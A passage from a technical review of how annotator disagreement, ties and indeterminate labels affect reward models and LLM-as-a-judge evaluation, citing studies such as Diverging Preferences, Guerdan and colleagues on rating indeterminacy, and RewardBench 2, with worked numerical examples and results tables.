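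The researchers also collected labels from eight language models with up to 8 billion parameters, counting the answer each model found more predictable as its preference. Pairs of models agreed strongly with each other, with a kappa of at least 0.75, but only moderately with people, and the overlap between the models' ambiguous items and the students' was below 0.07. These models are far weaker than current judges, and the more predictable answer is not always the better one. Still, the result suggests that agreement among models may not be good evidence that an item is easy for people.

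### Causes of disagreement

In an earlier study, *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in the answers themselves. They obtained the individual votes behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of 10,000 pairs and could choose a tie. For HelpSteer2, the researchers inferred each annotator's preference from separate helpfulness ratings and included the pairs that Nvidia had dropped for high disagreement. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs with only ties and slight preferences.

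The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. One pair can have several:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical detail | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
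| What the model says it can do | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from people's tastes rather than careless labelling. This is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators. Two answers can differ in length even when people disagreed about them for another reason. Counting the same features in pairs on which everyone agreed would have shown which features are associated with disagreement.

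The categories may also explain part of what Dsouza and Kovatchev saw. A reader who compares a 356-word answer with a 53-word one will almost certainly notice the difference in length, but may not think about length when rating either one alone. A cause of disagreement can therefore lie in the pair and still have little effect when readers rate each answer separately.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between a reward model's scores for two answers identifies pairs on which people strongly disagree. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a method ranks a random divisive pair above a random agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, even when trained on every vote instead of the majority. A model that also predicts a spread for each answer, like the later one from Fang and colleagues, reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2.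 A model that predicts the distribution of the 1–5 ratings reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. A developer who used either of these two models to filter pairs would still make many mistakes.

On MultiPref, an automatic judge named a winner about as often when people were divided (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). It named one in only 42.6% of pairs that most people called a tie, so it could detect similar answers but not divided opinion. When people disagreed over whether an answer that complied with a request was better than one that refused, the judge favoured compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%.

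Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from benchmarks that use automatic judges. This avoids penalising a model for a defensible policy, such as asking what an unclear request means, but it also removes the prompts where such policies matter most.

### One person, several defensible labels

Both studies treat each annotator as having one preference per item. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the case where annotators consider more than one label correct because the instructions are vague or context is missing. Forced choice requires these annotators to pick a single label.

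Let *O* be the set of options on the screen. An annotator's response set *S* is the group of options that the annotator considers defensible. Write h(S) for the share of people with response set S, and F(o | S) for the probability that such a person picks option o when allowed only one. The share who pick o under forced choice, and the share who would accept it, are

$$P(o) = \sum_{S} F(o \mid S)\,h(S), \qquad A(o) = \sum_{S \ni o} h(S).$$

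The first sum depends on how people break their own ties, while the second counts everyone whose response set contains o. For two answers there are three response sets: only the first, only the second, or either. Here are three groups of people who would all produce the running example's 75 to 25 split, if those who accept either answer toss a coin:

| Only the first | Only the second | Either | Pick the first | Accept the first | Accept the second |
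|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 65% | 15% | 20% | 75% | 85% | 35% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 50% |

A Bradley-Terry model gives all three groups a reward difference of log 3, even though a quarter of people in the first group reject the first answer and nobody in the third does. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning that each response set has its own option. A third button would achieve this here if annotators were told to press it whenever both answers were defensible.

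That button would still lump together all the reasons for a tie described in the first section. Response sets record how many labels a person would accept, but not why.

### Two judges swap places

Suppose people's response sets match the last row of the table, and a developer is choosing between two automatic judges. The percentages for the judges are shares of repeated runs:

| | Only the first | Only the second | Either | Pick the first | Accept the first | Accept the second |
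|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 0% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| Judge A | 75% | 25% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Judge B | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Judge B has the same response sets as people, but always picks the second answer when it accepts both. Under forced choice, judge A matches people exactly, while judge B is off by 25 percentage points on each option, a squared error of 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. If everyone may mark all defensible labels, judge A's error is 0.125 and judge B's is 0.

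The swap matters if the developer wants to drop every pair in which at least 40% of people would accept the losing answer. That share is 50% both among people and in judge B's estimate, so the pair should be dropped. Judge A, which wins under forced choice, gives an estimate of 25%, so a developer relying on it would keep the pair.

### How large the selection error can be

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. Judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges selected by response sets. In an earlier version of the study, with eight models, forced choice ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first on toxicity and Mistral Small seventh. Mistral Small was the best judge by response sets, and Claude's decisions to allow or block a text matched people's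 decisions 30% less well than Mistral Small's did.

The datasets in these experiments contained only forced choices, so the researchers reconstructed people's response sets by assuming a value for β. β is the probability that a person who picked the negative option, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one. If the first answer counts as the positive option, β is 0, 0.4 and 1 for the three groups that split 75 to 25.

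The researchers could measure β for the judges by running each item ten times in each format. For the fluency of summaries, it ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 among three models, so models differ in how they resolve the same doubt. For people, the researchers assumed values from the judges' range. The 31% is therefore the worst case under these assumptions, and nobody knows how close real annotators come to it.

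Some errors remain even when people's forced choices hide nothing. With β set to 0 for people to represent this case, GPT-3.5 Turbo still ranked first on the fluency task by one forced-choice measure. Its estimate of the share of fluent summaries was 28 percentage points further off than that of the least biased judge. On another task, inferring whether one sentence follows from another, the same judge was best by forced choice and in the final use.

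The choice of agreement measure also affects which judges get selected. Exact matches on a majority label selected poor judges even at low values of β. Comparing the full distribution of people's choices with the judge's, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence from people to judge, did nearly as well as response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Anyone who already has several forced choices per item can make this improvement without collecting new labels.

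### Questions with several right answers

Reward models can be tested on ties without asking people for preferences. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 102 questions with many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, without strongly preferring red to green.

The score for these questions combines two tests. Let c_max and c_min be the highest and lowest scores among the correct answers, and w_max the highest among the wrong ones. The natural reading of the rule is

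$$c_{\min} > w_{\max}, \qquad c_{\min}-w_{\max} > c_{\max}-c_{\min}.$$

Suppose a model scores "red" log 3 above "green", and "green" 0.8 above the wrong answer "brown". It passes the first test but fails the second because it assigns a higher probability to red beating green (75%) than to green beating brown (69%). Multiplying all its scores by ten would change neither result, so the rule can compare models whose rewards use different scales.

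In 2025, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model had the best overall score on the benchmark, 84.1, and scored 81.2 on these questions. LMUnit, a judge based on Llama 3.1 70B, scored 80.5 overall but 90.6 on these questions. Other leading models scored as low as 67 on them. Handling equivalent answers is evidently a separate skill, but these models differ in too many ways for the scores to show whether training on ties improves it.

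Later researchers often leave the ties out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excludes them because they don't fit an evaluation with one winner. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) also excludes them and counts any tie in a judge's scores as an error. *Diffusion Reward Models*, however, keeps ties as a category.

### Ties that nobody intended

Counting ties as errors makes more sense when the rating scale causes them. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 language models rate the answers to 5,000 prompts one at a time. The ratings clustered near the top of the scale, with some models giving even the worse answers an average between 7 and 8 out of 10. The ratings were also unstable, and over ten runs even the steadiest models gave their most frequent rating only 70–80% of the time.

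The researchers reported how often the answer that GPT-4 preferred got the higher rating, and how often it got at least an equal one. The difference is the share of ties:

| Judge | Scale | Right | Tie | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

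A finer scale removes ties from both judges. For Llama, about 72% of the net change went to right answers, so many of its ties had hidden a real preference. For InternLM, the change was split almost evenly between right and wrong answers, so its ties had been closer to real uncertainty, and the finer scale replaced them with guesses.

Girrbach and colleagues propose replacing the printed rating with the average of all possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. The ordinal probabilistic reward model described earlier also scores answers this way. Suppose a judge gives the first answer an 8 with probability 0.7 and a 9 with probability 0.3, and the second an 8 with probability 0.9 and a 9 with probability 0.1. The printed ratings would tie 66% of the time, but the weighted scores are 8.3 and 8.1.

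Two other remedies are to use the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked if an answer is good, and to train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. These are average accuracies on ten sets of pairs, in percent, with ties in the printed ratings broken at random:

| Judge | Printed rating, 1–10 | Weighted rating | Probability of "yes" | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
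| Selene-1 70B | 78 | 82 | 74 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 | 80 | 75 | – |
| Phi-4 | 74 | 80 | 76 | 80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74 | 64 | 78 | 78 |

Weighted ratings helped three of these judges by four to six points and hurt the fourth by ten, so a developer has to test weighted ratings on each model. The test sets contained only pairs with a clear winner. A weighted score almost never produces an exact tie, so it would produce a winner even between red and green. Anyone who wants to keep real ties needs a threshold below which a difference counts as a tie, as in the Rao-Kupper model.

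### The price of a fuller answer

Weighted ratings take only one call to the judge, but they require access to its token probabilities. Without that access, a developer can average the printed ratings from repeated calls, as *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* does, though ten calls cost about ten times as much as one.

For human annotators, the main drawback is the effort. Guerdan and colleagues warn that marking every defensible label may be more demanding and so make each rating more expensive, though they did not measure this. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators took slightly longer just to name one price, even though they did not have to consider each option separately.

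Annotators may also apply different standards. One may mark both answers as defensible whenever a case could be made for either, while another does so only if they are nearly identical. Under the model behind response sets, people with the same response set are also assumed to break ties in the same way. This assumption would fail if everyone accepted both the candid and the private draft, but some always picked the candid one and others the private one.

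To limit the cost, Guerdan and colleagues suggest collecting both formats for a small sample and using it to estimate how people turn response sets into forced choices. In their experiments, 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as complete response sets. But these ratings must also have been generated from the assumed β, and real ones would be noisier. On pairs like the running example, about 25 of 100 people would pick the second answer, and the estimate of β would depend only on those 25. An estimate of 0.4 would have a standard error of about 0.10, so the true value could be 0.2, where ordinary forced choices are still good enough, or 0.6, where they probably are not.
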